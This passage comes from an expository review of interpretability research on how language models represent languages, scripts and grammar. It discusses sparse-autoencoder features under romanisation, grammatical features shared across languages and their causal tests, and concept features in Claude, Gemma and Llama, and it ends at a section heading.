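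The similarity between native and romanised text was typically below 0.3 for both neurons and SAE features. Only Spanish scored higher, as expected for a language that already uses Latin letters. In Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity was low in every layer for SAE features but rose to about 0.3 around layer 9 for neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, it rose somewhat in the middle layers for both. Romanised text had near-zero similarity to English.

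The same pattern held in the two larger models, but it was weaker. Verma and colleagues give an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.11 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 for Llama 3 8B. If two sets are the same size, a similarity of 0.11 means they share 20% of their members, and 0.25 means they share 40%. So Verma and colleagues' description, "near-disjoint", fits Llama 3.2 1B much better than Llama 3 8B.

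The near-zero similarity to English also does not rule out that romanised Hindi and English have many active features in common, because the comparison could have left those features out. All eleven languages in the romanised run were in Latin letters, so a feature for Latin letters in general would have been active on all of them. A rule that selects features concentrated in a few languages would tend to discard such a feature.

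Removing the diacritics alone changed many of the selected features. The two romanised versions were only slightly more similar to each other than to the native text. Yet both are in the same language and script, so a feature for that language or script should have been active on both. The main difference between them is spelling, which also changes how the tokenizer splits the words.

### Whether the models understand romanised text

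A model's Hindi features might be inactive on romanised Hindi because the model can't read it. To test this, Verma and colleagues had the models translate sentences in native and romanised script into English, with eight example translations in the prompt. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which uses another language model to measure how close a translation is to a reference. Higher scores mean closer matches.

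| Source language | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanised | Gemma 2 9B, native | Gemma 2 9B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

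Verma and colleagues conclude that the models understand romanised text but process it with different features. That is a fair conclusion for Russian and Bulgarian, where romanisation lowers the larger models' scores only slightly. For Korean and Japanese the scores drop sharply, and the simplest explanation of the low feature overlap is that the models don't recognise the language. Hindi is in between. Llama 3.2 1B, the model behind most of the detailed results, scored only 0.14 on romanised Hindi and 0.42 on romanised Russian.

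ICU's fixed rules may be part of the problem, because they can produce spellings that differ from the ones people use online. Verma and colleagues used Dakshina, a collection of South Asian text with more natural romanisation, only for supplementary analysis because its texts are not aligned sentence by sentence.

### Shuffled words

Romanisation changes the spelling but keeps the word order. Verma and colleagues also changed the word order while keeping the spelling, by shuffling the words within each sentence, and then selected the features again. If the features depended on grammar, the new sets should have been very different from the original ones.

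Shuffling mostly did not change the sets. In Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity between the original and shuffled sets was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, including Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and those written in Cyrillic. Several Latin-script languages had less stable SAE features, but not less stable neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the SAE features were also stable. Across languages, the average similarity was about 0.60, well above the figures for romanisation.

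The results for Russian, Bulgarian and Korean, which put spaces between words, are better evidence that the features do not require word order than the results for Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Those three languages do not separate words with spaces, so a program that splits text at spaces would leave their sentences nearly intact.

This is compatible with the code-switching results. A model can detect that the surrounding words are Spanish even when they are out of order. The lower stability for some Latin-script languages also makes sense, because these languages share many word pieces and a short piece may be ambiguous without its neighbours.

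### Language families, grammar and sound systems

Verma and colleagues next asked whether the selected units carry information about how languages are related and structured. They used lang2vec, a database of language properties such as family, syntax and phonology (the sound system). For each neuron or SAE feature, they fitted a linear probe to predict one property from the unit's average activation in each language, then tested it on held-out languages. They scored each probe by $R^2$, the share of the variation in that property across languages that the probe explains.

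Units selected for both native and romanised text scored higher than units selected for only one version. But neurons still selected after shuffling scored about the same as other neurons, and SAE features still selected after shuffling scored lower than other features. Probes could predict language family from early layers onward, but phonology mainly from deep layers.

These probes used only about a dozen languages, so each test in the five-fold cross-validation covers two or three. Verma and colleagues also report the best score within each group of properties, which favours chance matches. This affects every set of units, so the ranking between sets may be sound, but the scores are weak evidence that a unit represents grammar.

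### Interventions on neurons

Verma and colleagues tested whether the selected units affect the model's behavior by changing them while the model was running. They intervened only on raw neurons, not on SAE features, so their results can't show what any feature does.

The romanisation experiment replaced the activations of selected neurons on Hindi text with their average activations on English text, and vice versa. It used 100 sentences per language and divided the new perplexity by the original, so a ratio of 1 means no change.

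| Text | Neurons replaced | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Selected for native text only | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |
| Hindi | Selected for native and romanised text | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| English | Selected for native text only | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
| English | Selected for native and romanised text | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The ratio of 0.31 in Hindi reflects a change of language rather than better Hindi. Verma and colleagues read the generated text and found that the model had often switched to fluent English, to which it assigns higher probabilities. In Llama 3 8B, the same intervention raised perplexity almost eightfold, which they attribute to the model sometimes switching to other languages, such as Bengali.

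This explanation works only if perplexity was measured on text that the model wrote itself, because a model that expected English would have higher perplexity on a fixed Hindi text. The starting perplexity is also strangely high. Perplexity fell by about 1,800 points on average, so it must have started above 1,800, whereas Andrylie and colleagues measured 9.92 for Hindi with the same model on FLORES+. The ratios are therefore not comparable with ordinary perplexity changes, and a ratio below 1 does not mean better Hindi.

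In their shuffling experiment, Verma and colleagues zeroed the neurons that survived shuffling. This multiplied Hindi perplexity by 2.79 in Llama 3.2 1B and by 4.35 in Llama 3 8B, while zeroing equal numbers of random neurons had almost no effect. With the surviving neurons zeroed, the generated text had Latin letters in the middle of Devanagari words. But the random controls were unstable in Gemma 2 2B, where zeroing random neurons cut English perplexity to 0.31 of its original value in one comparison.

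Verma and colleagues draw conflicting conclusions. In the main text, they write that the neurons that matter most are stable when the script or word order changes. In an appendix, they write that neurons tied to a script matter most and that script-independent ones are not causally important. The romanisation results for the Llama models fit the appendix better, because replacing the stable neurons changed perplexity by only about 5%. The Hindi result for Gemma 2 2B fits neither conclusion well, because the stable neurons also had a large effect.

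### What individual features mark

Another way to find out what a feature responds to is to read the passages that activate it most strongly. Andrylie and colleagues automated this for the 540 language-specific features of Llama 3.2 1B. They showed GPT-4.1 the 40 strongest examples for each feature and asked for a description. A model then used the description to predict whether the feature would be active on new text. The median accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

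Many language-specific features are described as responding to small parts of a language, such as suffixes, particles and function words. Descriptions of features in deeper layers tend to be broader. In an English sentence about a musician, features in layers 0 to 2 were active on words like "has" and "the", features in layers 4 to 8 on phrases, and features in layer 15 on almost the whole sentence. Two English features in layer 15 also respond to different styles, one most strongly to conversation and storytelling and the other to formal or factual writing.

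Some descriptions are narrow. Two Korean features, in layers 10 and 12, are described as responding to King Sejong and the invention of Hangul, the Korean alphabet. Thai has a feature for "Thailand", Portuguese has one for "Brazil" and Hindi has one for "Pakistan".

Those descriptions can't be complete. SAE-LAPE selects only features that are active in at least 98% of a language's examples, and very few Korean sentences mention King Sejong. These features are probably active on Korean text in general and most active in passages about Korean writing and history. Descriptions based on the 40 strongest examples don't cover a feature's usual behaviour.

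Some features activate most strongly on a language other than the one they are assigned to. Feature 97688 in layer 10 counts as Turkish-specific because it activates most often on Turkish, but it activates most strongly on verb endings in Romance languages. A Japanese feature is strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words, and a Vietnamese one on Cambodian place names. Andrylie and colleagues warn that their feature descriptions may be biased towards whichever language activates a feature most strongly. A rule based on mean activation, like that of Deng and colleagues, might classify these features differently.

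Two Russian features illustrate the difference between script and language. Both were active on the misclassified German sentence about a Russian chess player. Feature 121507, in layer 6, was active on the Cyrillic letters, while feature 56594, in layer 10, was active on the player's name in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. So SAE-LAPE can select features that are active in more than one script, although a name is an easy case because Russian names often appear in Latin letters.

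### Script, spelling or language

Many language-specific features seem to respond to the spellings and word pieces typical of a language in its usual script. Verma and colleagues interpret the low overlap after romanisation as evidence that the features encode script more than language, but script alone can't explain the results. In the language-identification test, SAE-LAPE features separated Spanish from Portuguese and Russian from Bulgarian, although each pair shares a script. The effect of removing diacritics is also evidence against a script-only explanation.

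Even this result may reflect the selection rule more than the model. SAE-LAPE keeps only frequent features, and letters, endings and function words make up most of what occurs often enough in any Hindi text. The rule therefore favours the surface features that romanisation is most likely to disrupt.

The thresholds can also remove a feature whose behaviour has not changed. Suppose a feature is active on about 11% of the tokens in a Hindi text, just above the 10% threshold. If the romanised version has 25% more tokens and the feature is still active on the same words, that share falls to about 9% and the feature drops out of the selected set.

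The set of neurons selected for a language can change even when that language's text does not. Romanisation leaves English unchanged because it is already in Latin letters, yet Verma and colleagues selected some English neurons only in the native run. This is probably because the selection rule compares languages, and the text in the other languages had changed. Some of the low overlap for Hindi or Russian could have the same cause.

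Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, avoided selection altogether. Serbian speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed mapping converts one into the other without changing the words. Karne ran 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, through five sizes of Gemma 3 and compared all the Gemma Scope 2 features that were active on the last token. These are the average Jaccard similarities:

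| Sentences compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

Changing the script of a Serbian sentence altered its active features slightly less than rewording it did. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts shared more features than unrelated Serbian and English sentences, which suggests that some features respond to Serbian in either script. The similarity between the active features for the same sentence in both scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

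The study is small and has no causal test. Looking only at the last token could also inflate the scores, because a full stop is the same in both scripts. But this would inflate the scores for unrelated sentences too, so it doesn't explain why the same sentence scores twice as high.

Karne's results and those of Verma and colleagues can both be right, because most features active on a sentence may be common to both scripts while the few that are frequent and concentrated in one language differ between scripts. The texts also differ. As *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) points out, Serbian readers and writers use both scripts, so the model has seen both in training. Hindi that a program has romanised with diacritics is much less familiar to the model.

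There is further evidence that models represent script partly separately from language. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) computed a direction at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B by taking the difference between its average activations on native and romanised versions of the same Hindi sentences. When they added these directions to the residual stream, the model answered a question written in Devanagari in romanised Hindi, with the meaning largely intact. They did the same for Arabic. The average of the Hindi and Arabic directions usually moved output in other non-Latin scripts, such as Cyrillic, Greek and Thai, into Latin letters. These results show that script can change while the language stays the same, although the directions are not SAE features.

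Native and romanised words also seem to be connected inside the models. *RomanLens* (2025) reports that romanised forms appear in the last six or seven layers before a model produces native script. This result also comes from reading out words early, but Deng and colleagues' objection to that method applies less to the last few layers. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of research on romanisation and other script conversion, cites experiments in which models encoded concepts the same way in native and romanised text.

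A more direct test would select features on text in a language's native script, then measure the same features on romanised text. Serbian would suit this test, since the model was trained on both of its scripts. If Serbian-specific features selected on Cyrillic text were inactive on the same sentences in Latin letters, that would be much stronger evidence that the features respond to script than a mismatch between feature sets selected separately on each script.

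## Grammatical features shared across languages

Spanish, Russian and Hindi all distinguish singular from plural nouns, but they use different endings and scripts. A model could learn a separate plural feature for each language or one feature for all three. The most detailed evidence that Llama 3 8B shares grammatical features across languages comes from Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They searched the model for features that influence the same grammatical concept in many languages, then removed or amplified them. They did the same with Aya-23-8B, whose developers balanced its training text across many languages, whereas over 90% of Llama 3's training text is English.

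### A probe for each concept and language

The study covers the 23 languages that Aya was trained on, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese. The sentences come from Universal Dependencies, a multilingual collection that labels each word's grammatical properties. Brinkmann and colleagues used 14 of these properties: four cases, masculine and feminine gender, singular and plural number, three persons, present and past tense, and negation.

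For each grammatical property and language, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a sentence contains the property. The probe is a logistic regression on the sum of the residual stream vectors for all the sentence's tokens, taken at the end of layer 16, the middle of the network. Longer sentences give larger sums and are also more likely to contain, say, a past-tense verb. A probe could therefore get some of its accuracy from sentence length, which affects the summed activation of any feature that is active on nearly every token. The researchers do not report controlling for length.

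They also trained their own gated SAE with 32,768 features for each model at the same layer, using 250 million tokens from The Pile, a mostly English text collection. In a gated SAE, one part of the encoder determines whether a feature is active and another determines how strongly. This keeps activations from shrinking as they do under an ordinary L1 penalty.

An SAE trained mainly on English might describe other languages badly. To check this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced Llama 3's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured the model's loss. On their scale, 1 is the model's normal loss and 0 is its loss when the activations are set to zero. The score was 0.93 for English and French, 0.90 for German, 0.85 for Turkish and 0.81 for Chinese.

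Directions learned mostly from English text capture most of what the model needs in other languages, which is some evidence that the model shares features across languages. But the SAE misses more in Chinese and Turkish, and what it misses may include grammar that these languages do not share with English. If so, the study overstates how much of the model's grammar is shared.

### Attribution patching

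An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about a property such as grammatical number, but not which features carry it. Activation patching is the exact way to find those features. A researcher takes two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The dog" and "The dogs", runs the model on the first, and swaps in one feature's activation from the second. The feature's indirect effect is the resulting change in a chosen measure, such as how much more likely the model is to produce "barks" than "bark". Testing 32,768 features this way takes 32,768 runs for each pair of inputs.

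Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If $m$ is the measure, $a_{\text{clean}}$ is the feature's activation on the first input and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is its activation on the second, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \left(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}\right).$$

The derivative is how fast the measure changes when the activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the size of the swap gives the change the swap would cause if the derivative stayed constant. The method needs only two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives for all the features at once.

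The estimate is wrong if the slope changes between the two activations. Suppose the measure is the square of the activation, and the swap lowers the activation from 3 to 1. The measure falls by 8, from 9 to 1, but the slope at 3 is 6, so the estimate is 6 × (1 − 3) = −12. Brinkmann and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages the slope at ten points between the two activations. In this example, the average is 3.8, so the estimate is −7.6.

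Even the simple version should be exact for the probes. The measure was the probe's logit, the score that logistic regression converts into a probability. The logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, which is itself a weighted sum of features plus an error term, so the logit's slope for each feature is constant.

The ranking measures each feature's effect on the probe and does not involve the model's later layers. A feature could therefore rank at the top for plural even if Llama 3 never used it to choose a plural verb.

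### How much the languages share

For each concept and language, Brinkmann and colleagues kept the 32 features with the largest effects. They measured the overlap between languages by Jaccard similarity, which reached about 50% for some concepts. For two languages, this means sharing about 21 of the 32 features. Two random sets of 32 from a dictionary this size would share 0.03 features on average.

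Random sets are a weak baseline because many features in a dictionary are rarely active. A better comparison is the overlap between different concepts. Brinkmann and colleagues took the features in the top 32 for at least two languages and found that pairs of concepts shared 13.9% of them on average. So some features influence the probes for several concepts, perhaps partly because of sentence length. The two overlap figures use different sets of features, but the gap between them suggests that much of the sharing between languages is specific to the concept.

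The overlap between singular and masculine was much higher, at 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues explain that many languages mark both with a single word form. For example, the French pronoun "il" is both masculine and singular, and changing either property changes the word. Models may also reuse units across constructions. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) reports such reuse for several kinds of agreement.

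Most of the influential features matter for only a few languages, but most concepts have several that matter for nearly all the languages studied. For example, feature 22860 is among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. Judged by its causal effect on the probes, it is language-agnostic among these languages. They include Arabic, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and German, so the feature's influence extends across six scripts.

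Some of the shared features are easy to interpret. Feature 31536 of Llama 3 activates on plural nouns, and Brinkmann and colleagues give examples in English, German, Finnish and Indonesian. Indonesian often forms plurals by repeating the noun, as in "lelaki-lelaki" ("men"), so a common ending can't explain why the feature activates. Feature 10710 activates on the past tense, with examples in English, German, Finnish and Dutch. Finnish was not one of the 23 languages used to select the features, so the Finnish examples are a small test of whether the features generalise. However, all the examples are hand-picked and in Latin script.

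The overlap was similar in Llama 3 and Aya for most concepts, with negation among the few exceptions. Brinkmann and colleagues infer that a model can learn shared grammar without balanced training text if it has enough text overall. They suggest that learning English deeply gives a model abstractions it can reuse, while a model trained on balanced text might start with separate features for each language and never merge them.

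Two models are too few to test this, because Llama 3 and Aya differ in more than the balance of their training text. Both SAEs were also trained on the same mostly English text, which could make the models look more alike than they are. Following features through a model's training would be more informative. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this for subject-verb agreement in three one-billion-parameter models, including the multilingual BLOOM, using crosscoders, which are related to SAEs.

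### Removing the shared features

Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated features and measured the effect on the probes. They call a feature multilingual if it is among the 32 most influential for at least two languages, and monolingual if it is among them for only one. These labels describe influence on a probe, so a "monolingual" feature may still be active on text in many languages. Brinkmann and colleagues do not specify whether they ablated features by setting them to zero or to an average value.

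Ablating all the multilingual features lowered the average accuracy of the Llama 3 probes to 61%. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter, ranked by the number of languages and the strength of the effect, lowered it to 64%, so the other three quarters made a difference of only three points.

Brinkmann and colleagues describe the accuracy of 61% as near chance. Chance is 50% for a yes-or-no question if both answers are equally common, but higher if one is more common. The result could therefore mean that a little information remains, or none.

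For comparison, they also ablated the monolingual features, and concluded that the probes rely crucially on the most multilingual ones. It is plausible that multilingual features matter more, but the comparison is probably uneven. The paper gives the size of the full multilingual set only as four times that of its top quarter, and it does not report how many features the monolingual set held. A multilingual feature can also affect the probes for many languages, while a monolingual one mainly affects the probe for its own language. For example, if 24 of the top 32 features for Polish plurals are multilingual and the other 8 are monolingual, ablating the multilingual set removes three times as many influential features from the Polish probe. A fairer test would remove equal numbers of features with similar effects.

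Low probe accuracy after ablating a feature doesn't prove that the information is gone. Suppose one strong feature normally pushes a probe towards "plural". Without that feature, the probe may label every sentence singular, even if weaker features still distinguish singular from plural. Retraining the probe after the ablation would show whether they do.

Brinkmann and colleagues go further on their project page, writing that ablating the multilingual features reduces the model's own ability to predict grammatical properties to near chance. The paper's ablation experiment measured the accuracy of the probes, which is weaker evidence about the model than its own predictions would be.

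### Changing the grammar of a translation

The translation experiment tests the model's own output. Brinkmann and colleagues gave the model short sentences to translate and changed one feature while it wrote. They tested tense, number and gender in English, French and German, and tense and number in Turkish, which has no grammatical gender. The procedure was as follows:

1. From the multilingual features for each concept, they picked by hand the one whose activity was easiest to interpret.
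2. They recorded the feature's highest activation over 20 million tokens of multilingual web text, then tried several multiples of that value and kept the one that worked best.
3. At each step of the translation, they set the feature to this value on the last token only, and left the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged.
4. They gave the finished translation to the model again without any intervention, and checked whether the probe for that concept now gave a different answer from its answer for the normal translation.

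Because the probe reads the finished text in a separate run, it can't simply detect the altered feature. The translation itself has to change.

Changing one feature often flipped the concept, for example from a feminine to a masculine pronoun, but for some concepts it often did not. Each setting had 64 examples, so a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

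They also counted how often the probes' outputs for all the other concepts stayed the same, and found that side effects were generally very rare. This count includes translations in which the intervention did nothing, so a feature with no effect would get a perfect score. The measure is informative only for concepts that the intervention often flipped.

In three examples from FLORES, amplifying a grammatical feature successfully changed the grammar of a translation. In a Turkish sentence about television news, amplifying the past-tense feature changed "is showing" to "showed" in the English translation. It also changed other wording, such as "plant" to "reactor". In a French sentence about whether certain animals are dinosaurs, amplifying a singular-number feature made the pronoun and verbs in the Spanish translation singular. In an English sentence about a man meeting two politicians, amplifying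 the feminine feature made all three people female in the German translation. The feature seems to push the whole translation towards feminine forms, regardless of which person is meant.

Other attempts failed or produced degenerate text, such as one token repeated endlessly. The best activation value had to be tuned separately for each concept and language, and it was often far above natural values. Changing several features together also had unpredictable effects. The need for separate tuning suggests that a shared feature can have effects in the same direction but of different sizes across languages.

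### Representing a concept and using it

Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output. They suggest that representing a concept is distinct from using it to generate text. They call this evidence anecdotal, but a more detailed study of a single concept found similar results.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced how Pythia-70M, a small English model, chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". After "the men in the park", the noun nearest the verb is singular, so the model has to get the number from "men". Solinsky and Pakhomov found features for plural nouns, for the plural subject of a main clause, and for producing a plural verb. Removing these features from a plural subject made the model write singular verbs, and adding them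 to a singular subject made it write plural ones. Other features also marked plural nouns but had no effect on the verb, even though a probe could predict number from them just as well.

Features for singular nouns and verbs were less effective than those for plural ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model represents plural explicitly and singular as the absence of plural. They found similar results in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though only for English. This asymmetry could help explain some of the failures in translation, because Brinkmann and colleagues tested number by steering translations towards the singular. If singular is mostly the absence of plural, suppressing a plural feature might work better than amplifying a singular one.

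### Agreement in 29 languages

Patching a model's components directly is another way to connect probe results to the model's own predictions. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) did this for subject-verb agreement in models from five families, including Gemma and Llama. They studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step, and did not use SAEs.

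Their prompts ask for the present tense of a verb and end with a pronoun and the beginning of the verb, so the model only has to supply the ending. For each head, they replaced its output on a prompt with one pronoun by its output on the same prompt with another, and measured

$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the model's preference for the ending that fits the "clean" pronoun over the one that fits the "corrupted" pronoun. If $\Delta$ is 4 with the clean pronoun, −2 with the corrupted one and 1 after patching, the head restores (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or half, of the difference.

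Gidi and colleagues then compared which heads mattered in each language. Languages that change the verb with person and number relied on similar heads, even when they were not closely related. Four languages without such endings, including Chinese, relied on much less similar heads, as judged by a related measure that does not require two different endings. English was in between and resembled the inflecting languages more in the third person singular, where its verbs take an ending.

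This is good evidence of sharing in the model itself, because the measure is the model's own prediction, but it has two weaknesses. A prompt that explicitly asks for a conjugation may activate a shared procedure for filling in verb tables, which the model might not use in ordinary sentences. The main comparison also ignores the sign of each head's effect, so a head that promotes the right ending in one language and suppresses it in another counts as shared.

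### English and Chinese in Llama 3.1

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) went beyond inflection to study 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, ranging from plural nouns to metaphor and politeness. They used Llama 3.1 8B with OpenSAE, a set of SAEs covering all 32 layers. For each phenomenon, they created 50 sentences that contain it and 50 minimally edited versions without it, for example by changing a passive verb to an active one.

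They scored each feature by two probabilities. The first, $\mathrm{PS}$, is how often the feature becomes active when the phenomenon is added to a sentence on which it was inactive. The second, $\mathrm{PN}$, is how often an active feature becomes inactive when the phenomenon is removed. They ranked the features by the harmonic mean of the two,

$$\mathrm{FRC} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{PS}\cdot\mathrm{PN}}{\mathrm{PS} + \mathrm{PN}},$$

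which is high only if both are high. GPT-4o then examined the ten best features for each phenomenon and rejected those that did not seem to match it.

Jing and colleagues compared English and Chinese by matching 24 linguistic phenomena that have the same function in both, then calculating the share of the English features that were also in the Chinese set. The overlap was greater for meaning and pragmatics (how speakers use language in context) than for word forms and sentence structure, and greater in the first 16 layers than in the last 16.

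English and Chinese have little inflection to share, because Chinese verbs do not change for person or tense and Chinese nouns have no gender. This could explain why the result appears to contradict Brinkmann and colleagues, who found substantial overlap for number, gender and tense. The result fits Gidi and colleagues' finding that sharing was strongest where both languages mark the same distinction. The finding for morphology is also based on very little data, since only two of the 24 matched phenomena concern word forms.

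Jing and colleagues also set features to 10 during generation to amplify a phenomenon, or to 0 to suppress it. GPT-4o judged whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent, and randomly chosen features served as controls.

| Phenomenon | Amplified: selected features | Amplified: random features | Suppressed: selected features | Suppressed: random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12% | 4% | 48% | 44% |
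| Linking verb | 52% | 24% | 48% | 40% |
| Causality | 32% | 20% | 40% | 36% |
| Simile | 72% | 52% | 48% | 52% |
| Politeness | 60% | 32% | 44% | 20% |

Amplification worked better than the control in every case. Suppression clearly beat the control only for politeness, and it did slightly worse for similes. With 50 trials, the four-point difference for the past tense is only two trials. Jing and colleagues suggest that when one feature is missing, others for the same phenomenon compensate. These results are not broken down by language, so they don't show whether a feature found in English would also change Chinese output.

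### Models trained separately

All the languages in a multilingual model share its weights and vocabulary, which may push the model towards shared features. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, plan to remove this pressure by using Goldfish, a collection of small models covering 350 languages, each trained on only one language. The models have the same design but share no weights or vocabulary.

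Zhou and Salhan would train SAEs on each model separately, run translations of the same FLORES sentences through all the models, and pair features whose activity rises and falls on the same sentences. Their score for two languages is the average correlation over all the pairs. With thousands of features, some pairs will match by chance, so they would compare the score with one from shuffled sentences. They would also test whether related languages have higher scores.

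Zhou and Salhan have a research plan but no results yet. They expect to find universal features for punctuation, numerals and similar marks. Such matches would be little evidence about grammar, because a sentence with a date usually has a date in every translation. A plural or past-tense feature that appeared in many of the models would be much more interesting, because it would suggest that languages lead models to similar features even when nothing forces them to share.

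### Shared grammar and script-bound features

Many language-specific features seem to depend on a language's usual script and spelling, since romanising a text mostly changes which features are selected. This is compatible with languages sharing grammatical features, because the two lines of research select different features from the activity of the same kind of model.

Suppose a hypothetical Feature H is active on most Hindi tokens in Devanagari and nothing else, and a hypothetical Feature P is active on plural nouns in every language. Andrylie and colleagues' frequency-based rule would select H as Hindi-specific. It would not select P as specific to any language, and probably not as shared either, because a feature has to be active in 98% of a language's examples and many sentences have no plural noun. Deng and colleagues' rule, which compares average activations, would give P a score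 near zero.

By contrast, attribution patching with a probe for Hindi plurals would pick out the plural feature P and miss the Hindi feature H. Suppose the activations of H add up to 40 in a Hindi sentence with a plural noun, and also to 40 in an equally long sentence without one, while the sums for P are 6 and 0. H cannot help the probe tell the sentences apart, so attribution patching gives H no effect and P a large one. Each method would miss the feature the other finds, even if both features were active on the same word. Both can be active at once because the residual stream is a sum and can contain one direction for Hindi in Devanagari and another for plural.

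Each method finds only a small part of what the model represents, so their results can't be combined to estimate how much of Llama 3 is shared across languages. The studies also examined different parts of the network. Brinkmann and colleagues used a single layer of the residual stream, while the romanisation study examined mainly feed-forward blocks across many layers.

Feature 22860 has an influence across six scripts, so a grammatical feature need not be tied to one script. But each language was in its usual script, so the result doesn't cover Hindi or Russian written in Latin letters.

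The translation examples are the most direct evidence that the grammar and language of a model's output can change separately. When Brinkmann and colleagues amplified the feminine feature, the pronoun "er" became "sie" and the male politicians became female, but the text stayed in German.

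## Whether features that recur across languages do the same work in each

A feature can be shared across languages because it responds to a topic or an idea instead of a grammatical property. Feature 4327 in layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B seems to be one of these. The language model Claude Sonnet labelled it "Olympic athletes" based on the passages that activate it most, and Gemini Flash Lite gave a similar label. The feature is active on a sentence about the Polish skier Maciej Krezel in English, in Russian and in Serbian written in Latin letters, but not on the same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic.

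One example is the multilingual concept feature in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, in which Karne tested whether such labels hold in several languages. This kind of feature is active on the same concept in more than one language, but that doesn't show whether the model uses it for the same purpose in each.

### Concept features in Claude, Gemma and Llama

The best-known examples come from Anthropic's Claude models, whose weights are closed. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers reported features in Claude 3 Sonnet that were active on one concept in many languages, including a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2025, they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found shared features for smallness and for opposites, and separate features for the output language. When they swapped in features for a different adjective,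 the model gave the opposite of that adjective in all three languages, which is causal evidence that the features have the same function in each.

Work on open models has reproduced the overlap more clearly than the swaps. Karne ran 300 FLORES+ sentences through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which Gemma Scope 2 features were active on the last token. The sets of active features for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences in the two languages. If the two sets are the same size, they share about 56% of their features instead of 23%. The general pattern was the same in Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope dictionaries.

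Karne then took the individual features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and discarded any whose label described the form of the text instead of its content. The table shows how often the remaining features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
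| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English and about twice as often as Russian. These ratios are probably too high, because Karne selected the features using English and Russian text, and the English and Russian test sentences are rewordings of that text. The selection can't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts, since he used no Serbian text to choose the features. He suggests that the model saw less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin script during training, which fits estimates of how common each script is on the web.

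The model may still represent a concept when the feature for it registers a miss. Karne checked only the last token, so a feature that was active only earlier in the sentence would count as a miss. A slightly weaker activation can also fall below the SAE's threshold and look like no activation. Activations often seem to be weaker in languages with little training text. Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, report that activations in such languages are up to 26% lower in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B. Karne adds that a more general feature may become active in place of the missing one.

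*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses circuit tracing to follow how parts of Gemma 2 2B pass information to one another on individual prompts in several languages. The model used similar components in all of them. But when the comparison also included the directions along which the components communicate, the traces grouped by language, and languages with similar syntax or a common ancestor had more similar traces. So a component can recur in every language while the signal passing through it differs. These directions are not SAE features, and the comparison only measures how similar the traces are, so it doesn't reproduce the swaps in Claude.

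### Features that start a translation

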